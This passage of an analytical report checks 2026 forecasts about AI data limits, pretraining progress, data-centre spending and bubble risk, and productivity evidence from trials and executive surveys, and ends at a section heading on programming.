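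**Curation** means removing duplicates, throwing out bad text and choosing the most informative examples. Models trained on carefully pruned datasets often outperform those trained on the full datasets. Curation changes the constants in the formula, so the model learns more from each token. In *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, Ari Morcos (2026) argued that better data lets developers get more out of scarce computing power. Morcos runs DatologyAI, a data curation company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

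**Distillation** trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns from clean worked answers instead of raw web pages, and often performs much better than expected for its size. However, someone has to build the teacher first, so distillation is better at reducing the cost of existing capabilities than at extending them.

### Two Stanford reports on the pace of progress

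Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, describes AI as still advancing rapidly, with no plateau in capability. Lynch highlighted Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on which the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%.

AI100's panel was gloomier in November. It credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but wrote that the approach "is running into data and compute constraints", as quoted by Smith. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that new high-quality data is scarce and computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

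The reports are mostly compatible, because the AI Index figures are about what models can do and the AI100 warning is about what goes into them. GPT-4o and o3 show how capabilities can improve while pretraining stays the same. The AI Index also discusses peak data at length, and the AI100 panel called the recent pace of development unprecedented. The panel did not forecast that this pace would last, writing only that the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five "if the current pace is sustained".

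They would contradict each other only if data and computing power were the only way to improve models, but they do differ in emphasis. A reader of the AI100 report would expect the slowdown to be in pretraining, and the best evidence on that came out twelve days later.

### Pretraining sped up

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to compare models and agree on safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures would help competitors.

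GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. On Raschka's definition, these losses mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.05 would take more than two years at the old rate and takes about four months at the new one.

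The figures have limits as evidence about peak data. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. Models could get better at predicting code even if the world were short of good prose. The most important gap is probably the lack of data on training computation, which Raschka wanted to see on the chart's horizontal axis. The loss could fall faster each year despite steeply diminishing returns if the company's spending grew faster still.

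Another explanation for the sudden bend is more mundane. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman had described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, the new rate may not last, but the slow years would also reflect one company's difficulties more than a general shortage of data, which would weaken the peak-data argument too.

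Anthropic's figures help a little. Its loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

Oddly, the trend in broader measures of capability did not change when the trend in OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better but gains less from thinking longer might not score much higher overall.

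Progress on those measures had sped up earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist noted that the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the AI100 panel was right about where much of the recent progress came from, even though pretraining was far from finished.

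The predicted levelling-off did not happen. Capability kept rising, and pretraining loss fell faster at the one company that published enough data for outsiders to measure the change. Landay's word fairly described OpenAI's loss up to December 2025, but it was out of date within about two months. Outsiders cannot judge the narrower suggestion that usable data has peaked, because the leading companies keep their datasets secret.

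### How far smaller models caught up

The AI Index's main example of what good data can do is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The model has about 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth of the 3 trillion in xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI says the two models have comparable results on several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. In the chapter's highlights, it attributes Olmo's performance to data pruning, deduplication and curation alone.

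Both claims are too generous. The chapter's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% on AIME and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, so the smaller model got three times as many answers wrong. The chart may show an earlier version of Olmo, but it is the evidence the chapter presents. Developers also trained the "Think" version to reason before answering, so curation can't be the whole explanation. The score is still impressive for a model of that size.

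Whether such a model saves money depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose an office gave each model 100 tasks and both failed as often as they did on AIME. The small model would fail about 22 and the large one about 7. If someone needs an hour to fix each failure, the small model creates about 15 extra hours of work, which could easily cost more than the office saves by running it. But the small model may well be good enough for sorting emails.

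It is hard to say whether the largest models still led overall. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but the AI Index warns that these figures probably understate growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish theirs. Estimates of training computation, which don't depend on disclosure, have kept rising.

Model size may matter less for some kinds of work. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) found that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on benchmarks in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Scores ranged from 60% to 90%, so a better model could still have scored well above the rest.

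The predicted move to small data has partly happened. Researchers are putting more effort into choosing and cleaning data, as Landay expected, although the AI Index evidence for this comes mostly from 2025 and so partly predates the forecast. Raschka expects some future gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to include in training. But that work involves choosing the right mixture of data, which doesn't require a smaller dataset, and no leading developer has shown that its best model was trained on less data than its previous one.

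## Data-centre spending and the talk of a bubble

AI companies got round the shortage of text partly by using more computing power, which costs money. Two of the outlook's scholars used the word "bubble". Landay told Lynch that investment in data centres would continue in 2026, but that "you can't tie up all the money in the world on this one thing" and that it seemed like "a very speculative bubble". Christin thought the bubble would not necessarily pop but "might not be getting much bigger".

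### What would count as a bubble

AI spending is a bubble if the income it later produces is too small to repay it, and a share price is a bubble if it is higher than the company's later profits can justify. These definitions can be tested, whereas people often use "bubble" to mean only that something looks too expensive. A fall in share prices doesn't prove there was a bubble, because prices can fall too far as well as rise too far.

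The income that would repay investment in AI data centres lies years ahead, so current demand can't show whether it will be repaid. A seaside town would be in much the same position if its 200 holiday flats were full every summer and developers built 500 more. The full flats would be good evidence of demand, but nobody would know whether all 700 would fill until the new ones opened.

It is also hard to say when a bubble has reached its peak. In February Fortune (2026) reported that investors were growing nervous because the technology giants were putting all their cash flow into construction. By June AI shares were slumping, and the Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) described investors who seemed to be having second thoughts. The largest spenders then set a record in the third quarter, so neither scare marked the peak of the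 spending.

### The year's spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta do most of the spending. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked what the four companies told investors to expect for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
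| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Capital spending by the same four companies was about $410 billion in 2025, according to a separate Tom's Hardware article from 2026. The top of the October range, $740 billion, would be a rise of 80%, and the bottom a rise of 76%. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September 2026. Over $210 billion of that came in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

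Not all of this spending is for AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion went to AWS, its cloud business, which rents out computing power. But the total also leaves out other large builders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that adding Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion.

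The companies expect to spend even more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, so Fitzgerald thinks the companies' combined spending will likely reach a trillion dollars.

Even these companies are running short of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and positive only at Microsoft. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine.

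### Promises for later years

The four companies and the software firm Oracle have also signed contracts for years to come, which Bloomberg totalled at more than $3 trillion in late October. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, splits the total into about $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet alone had committed to spend over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed to spend more than $800 billion, and some of its leases run for up to 30 years.

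Adding these trillions to the capital expenditure above would count some money twice, because a contract to buy chips next year becomes capital expenditure when the chips arrive. The trillions also include items that have little to do with data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and payments for licensed content.

Most of these promises do not yet appear as debts on the companies' balance sheets. *The Wall Street Journal* examined nine technology companies and found about $3 trillion of such obligations, roughly three times their existing leases and long-term borrowing. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026) retells the newspaper's main example, a huge data centre called Hyperion that Meta is to rent in Louisiana:

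- Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, and can extend the lease to as many as 20 years.
- If Meta leaves before the 20 years are up, it has to make up the bondholders' losses.
- Meta considers that payment unlikely, so it records no liability for the guarantee. The lease itself stays off the balance sheet until the rent begins.

This follows the accounting rules, but it means an investor who looks only at Meta's debts will underestimate what a fall in demand could cost. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts also arrived at about $3 trillion, for seven companies, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases already on the balance sheets.

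### What the AI companies earned

The best revenue figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

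Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. This cost about $5 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence that it sells AI for less than it costs to run.

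The much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, is an even worse measure of the business. Most of it was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments are the riskier part. It has agreed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments. Most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by use can cut back within days, and Anthropic would find it much harder to get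 out of a long lease.

OpenAI had a worse autumn. At the end of November its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion. It had barely moved in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's own target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Together the two companies had annualised revenue of about $118 billion, roughly a sixth of what the four big builders planned to spend in 2026. Chips last for several years and also serve advertising, search and other cloud customers, so income doesn't have to match spending within a year, but it has to catch up before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

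### A payback example

Suppose a company buys $100 billion worth of AI chips. The total they bring in, after running costs, is

T = m × R × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

- R is the revenue in the first year, here $20 billion.
- m is the margin, the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, here 50%.
- g is the yearly growth in revenue from these chips, here 20%. Revenue can grow as the data centre fills up and better software gets more work out of each chip.
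- n is the number of years the chips keep earning, here six. Alphabet uses about six years for servers and networking equipment in its accounts.

The chips bring in $10 billion after running costs in the first year, and this grows by 20% a year to $24.9 billion in the sixth. The total is $99 billion, so the company almost gets its money back. The table shows the result of halving one assumption at a time.

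| Case | Years of use | Margin | Yearly growth | Total brought in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 50% | 20% | $99 billion |
| Half the growth | 6 | 50% | 10% | $77 billion |
| Half the margin | 6 | 25% | 20% | $50 billion |
| Half the life | 3 | 50% | 20% | $36 billion |

Chip life matters most in this example because revenue is growing, so the last three years bring in $63 billion of the $99 billion total. Halving the starting revenue would have the same effect as halving the margin. A change in growth would do as much damage as a short chip life only if revenue fell steeply. If it fell by 20% a year, the total would be about $37 billion. A price war could cause such a fall, and Anthropic's price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

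This calculation leaves out interest. Even the US government pays about 5% a year to borrow for ten years, and at that rate the $99 billion is worth only about $82 billion on the day the company buys the chips. Counting buildings, which last much longer, would improve the result somewhat.

The six years in Alphabet's accounts are an estimate, and its accuracy depends largely on whether customers will still pay for 2026's chips in 2031. There is some reason for optimism now, because Anthropic paid extra for capacity at short notice, which it would hardly have done if cheap older chips had been idle. But a shortage now is poor evidence about 2031, because the companies plan to have built far more capacity by then.

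### The case that this is a bubble

AI100's panel concluded in November that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but that AI's economic impact did not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. The chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025.

 

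Defenders of the spending reply that infrastructure always pays off late. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the present with the early days of AWS, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. AWS now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* objected that AWS cost a fraction of what the industry is now committing. The objection is fair, because a company can survive a failed side project much more easily than a failed trillion-dollar investment. AWS is also a success chosen in hindsight, and many other things that companies built ahead of demand failed.

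*Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out would need $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030. To reach that by themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to double their combined revenue every year for four years. Bain's figure covers the whole industry, so they won't have to reach it alone, but few industries have ever grown that fast from such a size.

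Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, said OpenAI's flat autumn challenged the assumption that demand for AI is exponential. But he thought demand had probably shifted rather than collapsed, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing healthily. A shift away from OpenAI would still hurt Oracle, which signed a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI in 2025. Oracle's shares fell by 9.5% on December 4, to their lowest level in more than three years.

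Borrowing could spread the damage. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if these companies sneezed, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia. Amazon says it can fund its plan, which is probably true, but that doesn't mean the plan will be profitable.

### The case that demand justifies the spending

Customers are buying nearly everything the companies build. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Economists at the US Federal Reserve found further signs of strong demand. AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, and prices of memory chips and other inputs have surged (Carollo,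 Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

This evidence is weakened by the fact that part of the growth in cloud revenue comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing power from cloud companies, and that revenue would shrink if their investors stopped funding them. This is less of a concern for Anthropic, whose customers cover most of its costs, than for a company that pays its cloud bills with investors' money.

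Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. This could mean either that there is plenty of room to grow or that many firms have found little use for it. Sellers can't raise their revenue for long unless buyers gain something from AI.

Stuart Russell's version of the bubble argument in Pohl's survey has held up poorly, since Anthropic's revenue has multiplied and the supposed plateau in LLMs has not appeared. However, the companies responded by raising their spending plans, so they now need more income.

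The evidence doesn't firmly support either side. Demand has grown faster than most people expected, so the money is unlikely to be completely wasted. But the companies have committed to so much spending that even rapid growth could not be enough to justify it, and OpenAI's two flat months show that rapid growth isn't guaranteed.

### Delays and local opposition

Construction also faced limits other than money. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late, and the AI100 panel wrote that the build-out was straining supplies of energy and fresh water.

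Voters were a more sudden obstacle, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the US midterm elections in November. Places that hold such votes tend to have organised opponents already, so the results do not measure opinion across the country. Investors still took them seriously. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq share index had entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a peak.

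Delays have mixed effects on the risk of a bubble. They make overbuilding less likely and let the operators of existing data centres charge more while capacity is scarce. But a company that has already bought its chips loses some of their most useful years if the building or the power connection is late, and the payback example shows how expensive those lost years are.

### Landay's and Christin's forecasts

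Landay's forecast that data-centre investment would continue came true. As expected, it deserves little credit, and it understated the growth, since investment rose by some 80%. His remark that the investment seemed like a speculative bubble cannot be judged yet. It will not be clear whether the chips bought in 2026 paid for themselves until around 2032, when they will be six years old, unless a crash or a run of large profits settles the matter sooner.

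The most natural reading of Christin's forecast is that the rush of money into AI would not grow much more. That did not come true, as spending and commitments both grew enormously. But the forecast was only that the bubble "might" stop growing, and under the strict definition a bubble is the gap between spending and later income, which nobody can measure yet.

Share prices fit Christin's expectation somewhat better, at least late in the year. On October 29 Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value, its worst trading day ever, a day after announcing that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its overall results had missed analysts' forecasts and growth in its search business had slowed. On December 4 Nvidia fell by nearly 8%, though it was also late with a financial report and its chief executive had just faced senators over chips that ended up in China. According to the Associated Press'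 *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), the deeper worry was whether AI could produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Christin had also forecast more realism about AI, and by December many investors were asking realistic questions, though the companies they owned still planned to spend more.

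## Productivity gains and failed projects

Landay doubted that most companies buying AI would gain much from it in 2026. He told Lynch that we would "hear more companies say" that AI had not yet raised productivity, except in target areas such as programming and call centres. He also expected to hear about a lot of failed projects. Christin expected moderate effects in many cases, with "some efficiency and creativity gain here, some extra labor and tedium there".

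### Two kinds of productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. A bakery whose staff bake 1,200 loaves in 60 hours has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. It can raise that figure by buying a second oven, or by getting more bread out of the staff and oven it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP) captures only the second kind of improvement. It is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital. In the standard model, the two measures fit together like this:

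growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per hour worked

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. If capital per hour grows by 3% a year and TFP doesn't grow, labour productivity still rises by 1%. So the data-centre boom could raise US labour productivity somewhat even if no office had found a good use for AI.

Companies tend to look at sales per employee or profit, but neither always reflects real gains. If AI lets every translation agency work twice as fast, competition may halve the price of a translation. Customers would be better off, but the agencies' profits might not change.

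### Why gains on tasks shrink on the way up

In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues found that software developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Suppose an office worker gets the same 26% gain, but only on tasks that fill a tenth of a 40-hour week. Those four hours of work now take 4/1.26 = 3.17 hours, which saves about 50 minutes. The week's work takes 39.17 hours instead of 40, so productivity rises by 2.1%. The general formula is

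total gain = 1 / (1 − s + s/(1 + g)) − 1

where s is the affected tasks' share of working time and g is the gain on those tasks. The table changes the assumptions.

| Case | Rise in total productivity |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.1% |
| The worker spends 20 minutes a week checking the AI's output | 1.2% |
| The same, but only a quarter of the staff use AI | 0.3% |
| AI does the tasks instantly and nobody has to check them | 11.1% |

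The last row is the upper limit, because however good the AI gets at those tasks, the other nine tenths of the week take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Bottlenecks between people can wipe out even the 2.1%. If a team writes code faster but its only reviewer is already busy all week, the extra code waits for review and the team releases no more software than before.

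Reorganising work also takes employees' time, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory of how this distorts the statistics, which they call the productivity J-curve. If a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign how everyone works, statisticians count the hours of all 100 but don't count a better way of working as output, so measured productivity falls by about 5%. If the redesign later makes all 100 people 8% more productive, measured productivity ends up higher than it began. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J. The theory is plausible but hard to test early on, because a technology that never raised productivity would also produce the dip.

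These uncertainties lead to very different forecasts for whole economies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. It also cites Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which comes to about 16% over a decade.

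Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving there. For example, a 13% saving on 5% of the economy gives a productivity gain of 0.65%. The result depends almost entirely on those two inputs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel used a similar framework and estimated gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

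### Trials on single tasks

Randomised trials give the best evidence that AI causes productivity gains. In a 2023 trial by Noy and Zhang, access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for short writing assignments by about 40%. But short, self-contained assignments suit a chatbot unusually well, and few jobs consist only of such work.

In 2025, METR ran an experiment closer to real work. Sixteen experienced developers from large open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

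That mistake matters for most of the other evidence on productivity, because surveys rely on people's own estimates. It shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, although 16 specialists working on code they knew very well are too unusual a group to prove that everyone overestimates AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

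- For the original developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more.
- For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't firmly establish a speedup. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

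As an extreme example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 40 hours out of 100. If the developer left out the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would find no effect. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR is considering other designs, such as shorter and more intensive experiments.

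*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks, compared with an overall estimate of 6%. Its combined figure of 20% uses values deliberately chosen to favour AI, so it is closer to an optimistic case than a best guess.

### What companies report

Companies differ in how they use AI and what they gain from it, and estimates of how many use it vary widely. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share of businesses using AI at 18% in December 2025. A year later it was about a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Yotzov and colleagues put the US share at 78% at about the time of the Census Bureau's 18% estimate. They asked about a broad range of technologies, including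 image creation and robotics, and warn that sampling and question wording cause huge differences between surveys.

Their own survey is one of the best sources on what AI has done for firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms in the past three years. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity, which they defined as the volume of sales per employee.

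Counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, the researchers estimated an average gain of 0.29% over three years. This is close to the figure in the third row of the table above, where a quarter of the staff use AI and check its work. The true gain may be somewhat higher, because an executive who suspects a gain of half a percent may well tick "no impact". However, these executives have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment, so they probably aren't just guessing.

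The executives expected much more from the next three years, an average gain of 1.4%, and 2.3% in the US. Such expectations call for caution, because executives may be good at forecasting sales and still expect results from a new technology too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had.

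Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other financial executives at around the same time, and these executives reported larger gains. On average, they said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied much smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

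Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay before better work turns into revenue. That could be right, but METR's first trial suggests a simpler explanation, that the executives overestimated the gain. The surveys can't show which explanation is correct. They also aren't fully independent, because they share an author and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta took part in both.

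*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap in McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, which ran in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. The latter share was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%.

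Overestimation may explain part of this gap too, along with saved time that goes unused and savings that companies pass on to customers. AI's running costs also reduce profits. One in five respondents said such costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The price of a token has fallen, but Michael Chui, a senior fellow at McKinsey, says the number of tokens companies use has risen even faster.

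About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's earnings and said its value was significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of everyone else. That fits the J-curve, in which companies reorganise first and see gains later. But the group has only 92 members, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also has an interest in the result because it sells advice on this kind of redesign.

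The forecast that more companies would say AI had not raised productivity came true in part. Most companies said this or something close to it, but the only survey here that repeated the question found no rise in the share without a financial benefit. Much of the evidence also dates from the weeks around the forecast. The *number* of companies without a financial benefit has probably grown, because more businesses now use AI and the share that profit from it is flat.

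### Have the gains reached the US economy?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Statisticians had just lowered their count of US jobs by about 403,000 while output had stayed strong, which implied that each worker had produced more. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that the US was leaving the dip of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

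Carollo and colleagues, economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, disagree. They think AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and write that the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June and don't speak for the Federal Reserve as a whole.

The timing supports them. US productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, as Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) noted, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and most firms adopted it later. AI can therefore explain at most why the growth continued or increased, not why it began.

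The size of the jump is also a problem for Brynjolfsson's case, because growth of 2.7% instead of 1.4% leaves 1.3 percentage points to explain. The US executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, or about 0.1 points a year, less than a tenth of the jump. The finance chiefs' answers support his case better. If their revenue-based gains of 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025 held across the whole economy, AI would account for about a third to 60% of the jump. That assumption is generous, because more than 40% of the companies had not invested in AI by then.

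Later data showed rapid productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 but slower growth over the full year. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the official figure for July to September. The 3.6% is an annualised rate, meaning how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annualised rate of only about 1.6%.

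Productivity growth of 2.1% is healthy, but it is roughly the US average since the 1940s. It is also lower than Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025, although the finance chiefs had expected AI's contribution to about double in 2026. This doesn't prove him wrong, because something else may have slowed productivity growth and hidden AI's effect. But the gains from AI should become easier to see as more firms adopt it, and they haven't.

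The two sides disagree less about the future. Carollo and colleagues regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, because it is spreading widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. They also expect data centre construction to help, so that labour productivity would rise through capital per hour as well as through TFP.

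On current evidence, the Federal Reserve economists have the better argument, and Christin's forecast of moderate effects came true. The forecast applied only to "many cases", but it could still have been wrong if the effects had been larger or smaller.

### The 95% failure rate

*The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2025, stated that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. This is the best-known figure on failed AI projects, but many people have repeated it as "95% of AI projects fail", which is a different claim.

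The 5% who succeeded were organisations that had put a custom or task-specific AI tool into successful use. The researchers counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity, profit or both. They gave these shares for two kinds of tool:

| Stage | Custom or task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation looked into it | 60% | 80% |
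| It ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| It put the tool into successful use | 5% | 40% |

The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never looked into custom tools, and another 40% that looked but never ran a pilot. Among organisations that did run one, the failure rate was 75%. By the same calculation, only 20% of organisations that piloted a general chatbot failed to put it to use. These rates are for organisations, not individual projects, and an organisation may run several.

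The sample was also weak. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Conference guests are not a random sample of managers, and 5% of 52 organisations is about three. The researchers described the figures as only directionally accurate. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and its report recommended tools that learn and remember, as these agents are meant to.

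Another popular figure is a prediction by the research firm Gartner. In June 2025 it said that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk controls, as PPC Land reported. Nobody can check the prediction until 2028, and like the MIT figure, it was published before Landay made his forecast.

A high failure rate need not mean that money was wasted. A company might run five small pilots at $20,000 each, stop four after a month, and keep one that saves $300,000 a year. Its AI programme would be a success even though 80% of the pilots failed. A company with a low failure rate can also waste money, if it keeps paying for a tool nobody finds useful because no one wants to cancel it. McKinsey's figure of 63% of organisations without a reported profit effect isn't a failure rate, as many of them may be happy with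 what AI does for their staff.

Landay's forecast about failed projects cannot be judged, because "a lot" has no threshold and there is no good measurement of how many projects failed in 2026. People talked about failures just as much in 2025 as in 2026.

### The exception for programming

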